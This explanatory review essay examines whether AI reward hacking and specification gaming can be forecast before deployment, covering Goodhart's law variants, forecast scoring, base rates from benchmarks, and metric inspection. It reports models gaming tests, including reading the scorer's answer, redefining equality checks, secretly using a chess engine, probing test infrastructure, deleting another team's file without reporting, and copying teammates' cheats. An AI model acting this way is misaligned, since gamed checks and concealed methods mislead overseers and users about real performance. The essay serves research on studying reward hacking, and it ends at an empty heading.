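# Can metric gaming be forecast before deployment?

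## What metric gaming is and what a forecast of it has to say

Metric gaming is raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind the score. Schools, companies and governments run into it wherever they set targets. It is also a persistent problem in artificial intelligence, because developers commonly train a system by giving it a numerical reward and letting it find whatever behaviour increases it. That number is the *metric*, or proxy, and it only partly captures the *goal*, which is what the developers or users want. Researchers also call metric gaming reward hacking or specification gaming. They often trace the idea to Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

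Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a student who copies a classmate's homework answers to get marks. The marks are the metric, and learning the material is the goal. Copying is the *route*, the behaviour that raises the score. It works because the teacher marks the answers without seeing who worked them out, which is the *loophole*. In their AI example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

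*Optimisation pressure*, or how strongly a system optimises its metric, also matters. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, for example, or by how many candidate answers the system draws before keeping the best-scoring one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. A metric can therefore look sound for years and then fail when a stronger system optimises it, so a developer would like to know about the failure before release.

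### Gaming, error and goals left unsaid

The simplest way to tell gaming from plain error is to check whether the behaviour raised the metric. Copying raises a student's marks, for example, while getting a sum wrong lowers them. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to how the task is specified, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Someone who only cares about building good algorithms could even count the flipped Lego block as a success.

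Goal misgeneralisation is harder to separate from gaming. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as a deployed agent pursuing goals at odds with those encoded in the training objective. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching the kitchen, and trained only in houses where the kitchen is on the left, might learn to turn left. In a new house, it might then end up in the bathroom. The metric was fine, and the robot would score badly on it if it were still being scored, whereas a system that games its metric would score well.

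Some goals are never stated. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a lossy version of what the user has in mind, which includes the options the user considered and rejected. On that account, an assistant that follows the prompt literally but violates the intent is gaming, just as it would be in training. One objection is that a system can hardly cheat on a rule it never received. The user gets the wrong result either way, but whether such cases count as gaming affects how often gaming is said to happen and what the remedy is: different training if they count, a clearer prompt if they don't.

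### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures into four kinds by mechanism. They imagine a regulator who cannot see the goal G and so selects whatever scores above some threshold on a metric M. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure, and a Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure makes the statistical link between M and G collapse.

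*Regressional* Goodhart requires only random error in the metric. If M equals G plus random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. For example, if the goal and the error follow independent bell curves of equal width centered on zero, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts on height alone and gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests. This effect occurs with every inexact metric, but it is mild, since in this model a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

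*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pressure pushes the system outside the range where anyone checked the link between the metric and the goal. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low in storms beyond its design limit is a good guide to damage except in those storms, when accuracy matters most. Sometimes the true relationship changes outside the tested range, and sometimes it was always more complicated than the simple formula people fitted to ordinary cases.

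*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric that does not produce the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades does not change what they know. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for reward models, which learn from preferences to score another model's outputs. Informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers of no better quality.

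*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly legendary example from colonial India, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

The four kinds differ in how hard they are to forecast. For regressional effects, a forecaster who knows how noisy the metric is can calculate the shortfall. Forecasting extremal effects requires knowledge of conditions nobody has observed, and *Embedded Agency* calls these effects harder to anticipate because the change is sharp as the system scales up. Forecasting causal effects requires knowing what causes what. For adversarial effects, the forecaster has to guess what a capable agent will think of. The 2022 work on reward models left adversarial effects out, on the ground that its models were too weak to attempt them, and cautioned against extrapolating its curves to systems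 that could.

### Five questions inside one

"Can gaming be forecast?" is several questions, and a method can answer one well without helping with another. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant and rewards it for the share of visible tests its programs pass.

| Question | What an answer looks like | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Will gaming occur? | "There is a 70% chance that more than 1 in 100 programs will game the tests." | Over many such forecasts, check whether events given 70% happen about 70% of the time |
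| On which aspect of quality? | "Handling of unusual inputs will suffer most, then readability." | Compare the ranking with the measured losses |
| How much, at a given pressure? | "After 1,000 training steps, 4 in 100 programs will game the tests." | Divide the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller |
| When? | "Gaming will pass half of all outputs between steps 300 and 500." | Check whether the onset falls in the interval, and how wide the interval was |
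| By which route? | "The assistant will write the expected outputs straight into the code." | Compare the list of routes with what auditors find afterwards |

The first question is too easy if it only asks whether gaming is possible. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. If every possible policy (way of behaving) is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where either it or the true reward function is constant. Forecasting that a metric *could* be gamed is therefore almost uninformative. A useful forecast predicts whether a particular training process will lead to gaming, and specifies a threshold for what counts as gaming.

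An answer to the second question can be modest. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, takes a list of quality dimensions and a list of evaluation probes, and flags the dimensions that the probes cover poorly. If no probe tests for honesty, the library puts honesty at the top of its list of risks before training begins. The list doesn't give a rate or a date, but someone can later test it by measuring whether honesty fell more than the other dimensions.

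Pushing a metric further can stop helping the goal, or it can harm it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes these as the weak and strong forms of the law. Which form applies depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not too rare. Anyone forecasting that gaming will "get worse" under pressure should specify which form they mean. They should also specify the amount of pressure, because the rate of gaming at 100 training steps may be a poor guide to the rate at 10,000.

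Measurements at the start of training are not enough on their own to answer the "when" question. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects answers and sometimes accepts hacked ones. Its runs began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of hacks among the accepted answers. In one condition, correctness rose briefly and then fell while the checker's reward kept climbing. In another, both rose through the end of the plots. The rejected answers caused the difference, because they affect the direction in which training moves the model. A forecast based only on the starting rates would have been the same for both conditions.

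OpenAI found a new route to metric gaming in GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The company calls this calculator hacking. A general forecast that the model would misuse its tools might have counted as partly right, but a forecast of the route would have had to describe this behaviour, or one similar enough that a monitor built for it would also have caught calculator hacking.

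### Keeping score

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to score such forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their team at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, only some of which were metric gaming, and fixed the predictions before looking at the outcome.

The least demanding test is direction: did the rate go up or down, as predicted? After that comes the size of the error, which they express as a multiple. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the arithmetic in plain terms. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of 1.5 times means a forecast of 15 or of 6.67. Ratios suit rare behaviour better than differences do. For calculator hacking the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the outcome 35.2. The difference is about three hundredths of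 a percentage point, which sounds like a triumph. The ratio is 21. (A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to every count K and one to the number of cases N, and use (K + ½)/(N + 1).)

People use "calibration" in two senses, which can cause confusion here. In weather forecasting, it means that rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Williams and colleagues use it to mean how close a predicted rate is to the observed rate. Checking calibration in the first sense requires many forecasts, and so far few developers have published even one set.

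For their statistical tests the team used a likelihood score, which asks how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast rate p were true:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true rate. The likelihood score and the multiple can rank forecasts differently. The likelihood score depends mostly on common behaviours, while the multiple treats a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 the same as a rise from 100 to 200. A reader who cares about rare and serious failures will want the multiple.

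Any of these figures should also be compared with a "no change" baseline, which copies the rate from the previous release. This baseline was hard to beat. Measured by likelihood, the OpenAI forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Many rates had hardly moved between releases, so the previous rate was already a very good forecast. A small average error may therefore show only that little changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts came closer than "no change" in 8. The baseline also can't predict a route to gaming that has never appeared before, which is where a developer needs help.

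### Fixing the definition first

This scoring works only if the forecaster and the judge agree on what counts as gaming. A small chess experiment shows how much can depend on that agreement. Researchers have used chess to study gaming for some time. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the set-up unprompted, while older models did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

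In November 2026, Minh Hoang repeated a later test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the task as an evaluation of the model's "ability to play chess" in which only a win would score. Astra had access to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not mention engines. Astra read it, played 5 games without using Stockfish, and lost all 5.

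Five games is a small sample, and zero in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. That is still far below 20 in 20, and further trials of ten games each also found less engine use. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. With a linked definition that read "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in three out of ten.

The wording of the task changed what the model did, while the definition of gaming changes the measured rate even when the behaviour stays the same. In the first 20 games, the rate is 100% if gaming means letting an engine choose the moves in a test of one's own play, but zero if it means breaking a stated rule, because the prompt stated no rule about engines. Hoang argues for distinguishing a failure to infer an implicit rule from a knowing breach of an explicit one. Brendan Long replied that this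 gives little comfort in practice, because an experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, whereas a user has to know before asking. Both points seem right, and they call for two different forecasts.

Other details of the set-up also affect how often a model games the metric. In echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a September 2026 pilot, Astra ran at medium reasoning effort and used the engine in 3 of 10 games, compared with 18 of 20 in a published study with a different arrangement. A forecast of "the rate at which Astra cheats at chess" would therefore have no right answer unless it specified the set-up.

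*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms called reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It advises against combining them into one rate. Williams and colleagues wrote a grading prompt for each category, froze it before the forecast, and ran the same prompt on real conversations after release. The grader may be imperfect, but it makes the same kind of mistake in the forecast and in the measurement after release.

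### Two positions

Researchers disagree about what such forecasts can be based on. The structural position holds that gaming follows from properties of the metric, the optimiser and the task that can be measured in advance. Wang and Huang (2026) give the strongest version in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that quality has many dimensions, that any evaluation covers fewer of them, that effort is limited, and that the agent responds to evaluation. They prove that, under these assumptions, an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. The argument adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about employees with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Wang and Huang add that an AI developer can inspect the reward model and compute, for each dimension, the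 ratio of the weight that drives the agent to the weight the designer would have wanted. A ratio above one predicts excess (flattery, say, if the reward model overvalues pleasing the user), and the lowest ratios mark what the agent will neglect. They say that this gives the direction and relative severity of gaming before deployment. In their view, patching exploits one at a time doesn't address the cause, so new ones will keep appearing wherever the evaluation does not reach.

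On the empirical view, people discover the routes by running systems and watching what they do. Much of the support for this view comes from cases like those in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI behaviour that surprised the experts working on the systems, 16 of them newly recorded. Some agents exploited a flawed reward, and others got past limits in their environment that the developers had thought firm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that specialists keep missing such behaviour because a task rests on assumptions that never occurred to its designer. One such assumption let a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. Designers cannot check assumptions they don't know they have made. On this view, a forecaster may be able to say that something will go wrong, and perhaps roughly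 how often, but can learn the route only from experience. That experience can be someone else's, and Dharna and colleagues have opened a public repository for further cases in the hope that a shared record will help others anticipate new ones.

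## Using records of past gaming as a base rate

An insurer pricing a policy for a new driver starts from how often similar drivers have crashed, then adjusts for what it knows about this one. A forecaster can estimate the risk of metric gaming in the same way. The starting figure is a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. To calculate it, the forecaster needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases that count as similar, and a denominator, the number of cases in that set, including those where no gaming occurred.

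Suppose assistants similar to the coding assistant rewarded for passing visible tests gamed their tests in 30 of 1,000 past runs. The base rate is then 3%, and the forecaster might raise the estimate to 5% because the new assistant will work on harder problems. But the base rate depends on which assistants count as similar, which could be earlier models from the same developer or every model that writes code. For many years, researchers also had mostly anecdotes about gaming, with hardly any data on how many runs the cases came from.

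### The collections of cases

Krakovna and colleagues keep the best-known list of specification gaming examples. It began in 2018 as a merger of several older lists, and researchers have been sending in cases since. By 2020 it held about 60 examples. An entry typically gives the goal the designers intended, the goal they specified, and what the system did.

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for first-hand accounts of results that surprised them. Digital evolution repeatedly copies the highest scorers with random changes, so it steadily selects for whatever the score measures. Many of the stories had circulated only as laboratory folklore. Not all of them involve gaming. In some, the results were just better than the researchers expected, or evolution independently produced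 something already found in nature.

The same few kinds of gaming recur in both collections. Some systems find a trivial solution that satisfies the measure as written, like the simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast movement but instead grew tall and fell over. Others exploit a bug in the simulator, collect points meant only to encourage progress, mislead the judge, or interfere with the checker.

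### What an analyst could have known

Past cases help a forecaster only if the next case resembles them in a relevant way. Four examples show the extent of that resemblance.

The first two come from the DeepMind researchers' list, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells both. In a boat-racing game, the boat sped in circles collecting powerups and never completed the race. An analyst who read the rules could have known the family and the loophole, because the score did not depend on finishing and the targets reappeared after a while. The analyst could even have worked out the route with a little arithmetic, by comparing the points from an endless loop with the points from a finished race.

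In the other case, a person watched a simulated claw and judged whether it had grabbed a ball. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked the same. The general kind of gaming was again foreseeable, since a picture can mislead a judge who sees nothing else, and a careful analyst would have noticed that a single camera view gives little sense of depth. The exact method was harder to foresee, though someone who asked how an empty claw could look full might have thought of it.

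In one of the digital evolution stories, software evolved repairs for faulty programs. The researchers scored each repair by comparing its output with the correct output, which they kept in a text file. One evolved program deleted the file and printed nothing, so the comparison found no difference and the program received full marks. Someone could have found the loophole beforehand by checking the file permissions, but few people at the time would have considered that a buggy program might tamper with its own test.

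In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer would check the program's output against a known correct answer. o3's program found the scorer's answer in the running software, returned it, and switched off the step that made the timing accurate. An analyst who knew the earlier case of the deleted file could have predicted this general kind of gaming. Reading the scoring code would also have exposed the loophole, because the program could access the answer. But an analyst who had listed only copying the scorer's answer would have missed another example, in which o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the correct answer came out true.

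Hindsight makes all four cases look easier to predict than they were. An analyst reading the rules of the boat game in advance would have listed many other loopholes that no system ever used, and nobody has a record of those lists. Past cases are good evidence that a family of loopholes exists and help an analyst decide where to look, but they are much weaker evidence about which loophole a given system will find.

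### Why a list gives no rate

If the 60 cases on the 2020 list came from 600 projects, one project in ten produced a case of gaming, but if they came from 60,000, only one in a thousand did. The list would look the same either way because nobody submits entries about metrics that held up.

Lists also leave out gaming that nobody noticed. This omission has the opposite effect, making gaming look less common, so a forecaster can't tell whether a list overstates or understates how common gaming is. People are also more likely to notice and share a video of a claw hovering in front of a ball than to notice an assistant that flatters its users slightly too much.

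A longer list has the same problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, and a language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. To turn that share of complaints into a rate of gaming per session, a forecaster would need to know how many sessions the complaints came from and how often users who ran into gaming noticed it and posted about it. If there were ten million sessions, for example, the 217 reports would imply gaming in about 0.2% of sessions if users reported one case in 100, and in about 22% if they reported one in 10,000. Sampling sessions regardless of how they went avoids relying on user reports. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this with 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in around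 2%.

The base rate also depends on which denominator is used. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. When the prompt didn't include an instruction against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it.

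Part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks and solved 26.1% honestly, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37% of passing runs. The rest of the gap comes from what each auditor looked for and which models they tested. NIST, the US standards agency, got the 0.3% figure by counting Cybench runs where an agent solved the task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. It found three such runs for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, several of which were older. Kouremetis also caught models reading flag files from the test's own infrastructure.

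### Studies that count every run

METR's 2025 evaluation of o3 shows how much the rate of gaming can vary even for one model. It used HCAST, a set of tasks covering a wide range of software work, and RE-Bench, a set covering AI research engineering. An early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST. On RE-Bench, gaming was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 did it in every run METR generated. METR suggests that gaming was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran on different supporting software, so the cause remains uncertain.

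Human test-takers would have been a poor reference class. METR paid people for high scores on the same tasks and knows of only one who gamed them the way the models did.

All of these counts are probably too low. METR found suspicious runs by looking for unusually high scores and, separately, by having another model read the transcripts. It compared the two methods on runs from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score check found three cases, and the transcript reader found four, including two of those three. If the reader catches two thirds of all gaming, its four cases imply a total of six, one of which both methods missed. This estimate is based on very few cases. It may also be too low, because it assumes that the methods miss cases independently, and subtle gaming that barely raises the score would tend to escape both.

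Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) make a broader comparison in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model has to complete several small writing tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the checker tests only whether every answer has the right format. The model games the check if it invents an answer without indicating that the description was missing. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

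The customer service setting deals neatly with the problem of honest mistakes. The model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. Leaving it out once might be forgetfulness, so the researchers measured how much more often the model left it out for angry customers than for friendly ones. (They counted negative differences as zero, so chance variation can make an innocent model look slightly guilty but never the reverse.)

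Every frontier model in the study gamed the metric at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are now old, so the comparisons between them matter more than the rates themselves.

The widest set of figures for current models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking score, available for 20 models, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

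Gray Swan's definition of gaming covers more than fooling a scorer. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A developer who defines gaming more narrowly should expect a lower rate. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

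### How much 0.8% can tell a forecaster

A score of 0.8% may come from very few events. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had only one variant, each model had 25 × 5 = 125 runs, and 0.8% is exactly one run.

A 95% interval shows which true rates fit that result reasonably well. The lower end is the rate p at which one or more gamed runs in 125 would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

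1 − (1 − p)^125 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.02%

The upper end is the rate at which one or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^125 + 125p(1 − p)^124 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 4.4%

So the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 23. A company that plans to run the agent a million times could see between about 200 and 44,000 incidents.

The number of runs probably wasn't 125 for every model, since scores of 1.1% and 4.1% don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125. This suggests that some scenarios had several variants. More runs would narrow the interval. For example, two gamed runs in 250 also give 0.8%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 2.9%.

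The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which can make the interval too narrow because five attempts at the same scenario tend to go the same way. METR's results are an extreme example, with gaming in every run of one task and hardly any across hundreds of others. If all of Astra's gaming came from one scenario, a user with new kinds of task should probably treat the result as one scenario in 25, or 4%. The interval for the share of scenarios in which the model would game then runs from 0.1% to about 20%.

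None of this changes the broad ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a published interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so Astra's lead over it might be due to chance. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is far outside both models' intervals.

### What the spread between models does to a base rate

The highest of the 20 scores on the tracker is 78 times the lowest, so their average would be a poor forecast for almost any particular model. A forecaster who knows only that the new system is "a frontier model" should give a range that covers most of that spread.

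The spread matters much less for a yes-or-no forecast. Of the 20 models, 19 cheated in more than 1% of runs, so the base rate for passing that threshold in these scenarios is 95%. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to guard against overconfidence in small samples, lowers it to 91%. The data therefore support a fairly confident forecast of whether a model's gaming will pass a low threshold, but only a very vague forecast of how common it will be.

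Rates vary less in other tests. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a run on its cybersecurity tasks as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models, with 475 runs each. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to read the transcripts may have missed some cases. A forecaster with only these five models to go on would have been fairly confident that the next one would cheat in around 10% of runs. If the tests were comparable, that forecast would have been badly wrong for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

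One remedy is to narrow the reference class to one developer. Past results for Claude models across several tests give less reason to expect a low rate from the next one than Gray Swan's tracker does. On that tracker, the seven lowest scores all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the figures below come from Rogero's review. One is from an audit of solutions to real software problems by Cursor, which makes a code editor, and the other is from METR's work with an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode.

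| Model | Test | Gaming rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% | Runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | 4.1% | Runs, averaged over scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 14.1% | Runs, averaged over scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, in Rogero | 63% | Successful solutions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early MirrorCode, in Rogero | About 80% | Attempts |

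The tasks seem to affect the gaming rate at least as much as the developer does. Even on a fixed test, the rate can change quickly between models, as it did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Using Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate to forecast those of the Gemini 4 models, which ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, would have overestimated them by a factor of three to eight.

According to The Decoder, AISI says that cheating depends substantially on the techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, and "not just raw capability". If so, the best reference class is models trained in similar ways. A developer can assemble one from its own past models, but outsiders usually don't know enough about the training to do so.

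### Adjusting for the new system

The largest adjustment often has nothing to do with the model. A run can involve gaming only if there is a loophole within reach, so the overall rate is a product:

gaming rate = share of tasks with a reachable loophole × share of those in which the model uses it

Thaman's benchmark and the eight-setting suite deliberately include an opportunity to cheat in their tasks, so they mostly measure the second factor. Suppose a model takes the opportunity 30% of the time in such a suite, but only 5% of a company's real tasks have a reachable loophole. The company should then forecast gaming on 1.5% of its tasks, and using the suite's 30% would overstate the rate twentyfold. A difference in how many tasks have reachable loopholes may also partly explain why o3 gamed RE-Bench so much more than HCAST.

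For the second factor, there is some evidence on how training changes the rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. If an earlier version of an assistant gamed 4% of its tasks, the same increases would put the new one between 5.3% and 10.8%. On coding tasks the average rise was 301%, which would mean about 16%. Some of this increase may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to cheat. Giving models more time to reason also raised the rate slightly on average, but lowered it in at least one setting for every model.

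Telling a model not to cheat may justify lowering the base rate, but the effect of such instructions has varied. On one RE-Bench task, METR found that o3 planned to game the scoring in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 14 of 20 when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. When asked to use only methods the task's designer would have intended, it planned to game the scoring in 19 of 20 runs, though this is too few runs to show that the request backfired. Kouremetis cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% with a strict prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a forecaster who relied on the most common past method would have looked for the wrong kind of cheating.

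What an agent sees its teammates do can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A base rate from agents working alone could therefore be far too low for the same model in a team.

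A new system is usually more capable than the ones in the reference class, so it would help to know whether more capable models game more. The evidence that Rogero gathers is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Claude models, but on SpecBench more capable models gamed less. Thaman adds that a model that doesn't game standard tasks may start gaming harder versions of them, and people tend to give more capable models harder work. Since the direction of the effect is unclear, a forecaster has little reason to raise or lower the estimate for a more capable model, but good reason to widen the range around it.

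## Examining a metric for weak points before anything is optimised

Besides base rates from other systems, a developer can inspect the metric itself before training a new system. The strongest structural claim is that this inspection is enough to compute the direction of gaming, meaning which aspects of quality the system will overdo and which it will neglect. Economists first developed this idea to explain why paying people for results can go wrong.

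### Where employees put their effort

Suppose a school wants its teachers to raise test scores and make pupils curious, but it can only measure the scores. If it pays a bonus for scores, teachers lose potential bonus money for every hour they spend on curiosity. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models workers who divide their effort among several tasks. In the model, workers shift effort towards whatever the employer measures and rewards. This is why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. A fixed wage does little to encourage either task, but that may be better than strongly encouraging one at the expense of the other.

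George Baker, another economist, worked on how to measure the mismatch. Sloof and van Praag (2014) explain in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* that Baker's idea of distortion depends on how well the effect of effort on the metric aligns with its effect on the goal. Each effect can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate per activity, and the distortion is the angle between the two arrows.

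In a simple version of the model, the cost of each activity rises with the square of the effort put into it, and nobody minds risk. Let d be the goal's arrow and y the metric's. A worker paid b per unit of the metric chooses effort b·y, which produces value b(d·y) at a cost of b²(y·y)/2. If the employer picks the best possible b, the surplus (value minus cost) comes to this share of the ideal:

(d·y)² / [(d·d)(y·y)] = cos² of the angle between d and y

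For the school, suppose scores and curiosity are equally valuable, so the goal is (1, 1). A bonus on scores alone has the arrow (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the goal, and achieves half the ideal surplus. A test that also gives curiosity half weight, (1, 0.5), achieves 90%. Now add a third activity, drilling old exam papers, which teaches nothing but raises the metric by 2 per unit of effort. The goal becomes (1, 1, 0), and even a metric that gives scores and curiosity full weight, (1, 1, 2), achieves only a third of the ideal surplus.

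So the angle can rank one metric above another before anyone is paid. But the analyst had to know about the old exam papers.

### Why "this metric can be gamed" is almost always true

Computer scientists first tried to divide metrics into safe and unsafe ones. Skalse and colleagues call a metric unhackable if a higher score can never mean a worse result. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A metric that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner. A metric that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner.

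That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, scores 0.9 on the metric and is worth 0.9 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for taking that action there times how often the policy does so. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The only exceptions are a reward function that gives every policy the same expected reward, and a metric that ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. The problem remains even among policies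 that score close to the maximum on the metric, or among nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room for that small change.

Safe metrics do exist when the system has only a finite list of possible policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction to that theorem, which fails if the frequencies for all the listed policies lie on a single line. But training can adjust a language model's output probabilities by tiny amounts, so the finite case is of little help to the model's developers.

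The theorem applies to nearly every metric, so it can't rank them. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, hand-made proxy rewards led to gaming in five of nine settings, but the theorem would very probably have classed all nine as hackable. Its definition also counts harmless disagreements between metric and goal, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle earn a low score while solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to reach it, and they warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive a standard and requires only that a metric correlate with the goal in the behaviour of some reference system. A forecaster needs a measure that varies from one metric to another, and preferably from one aspect of quality to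 another.

### Computing the direction of gaming

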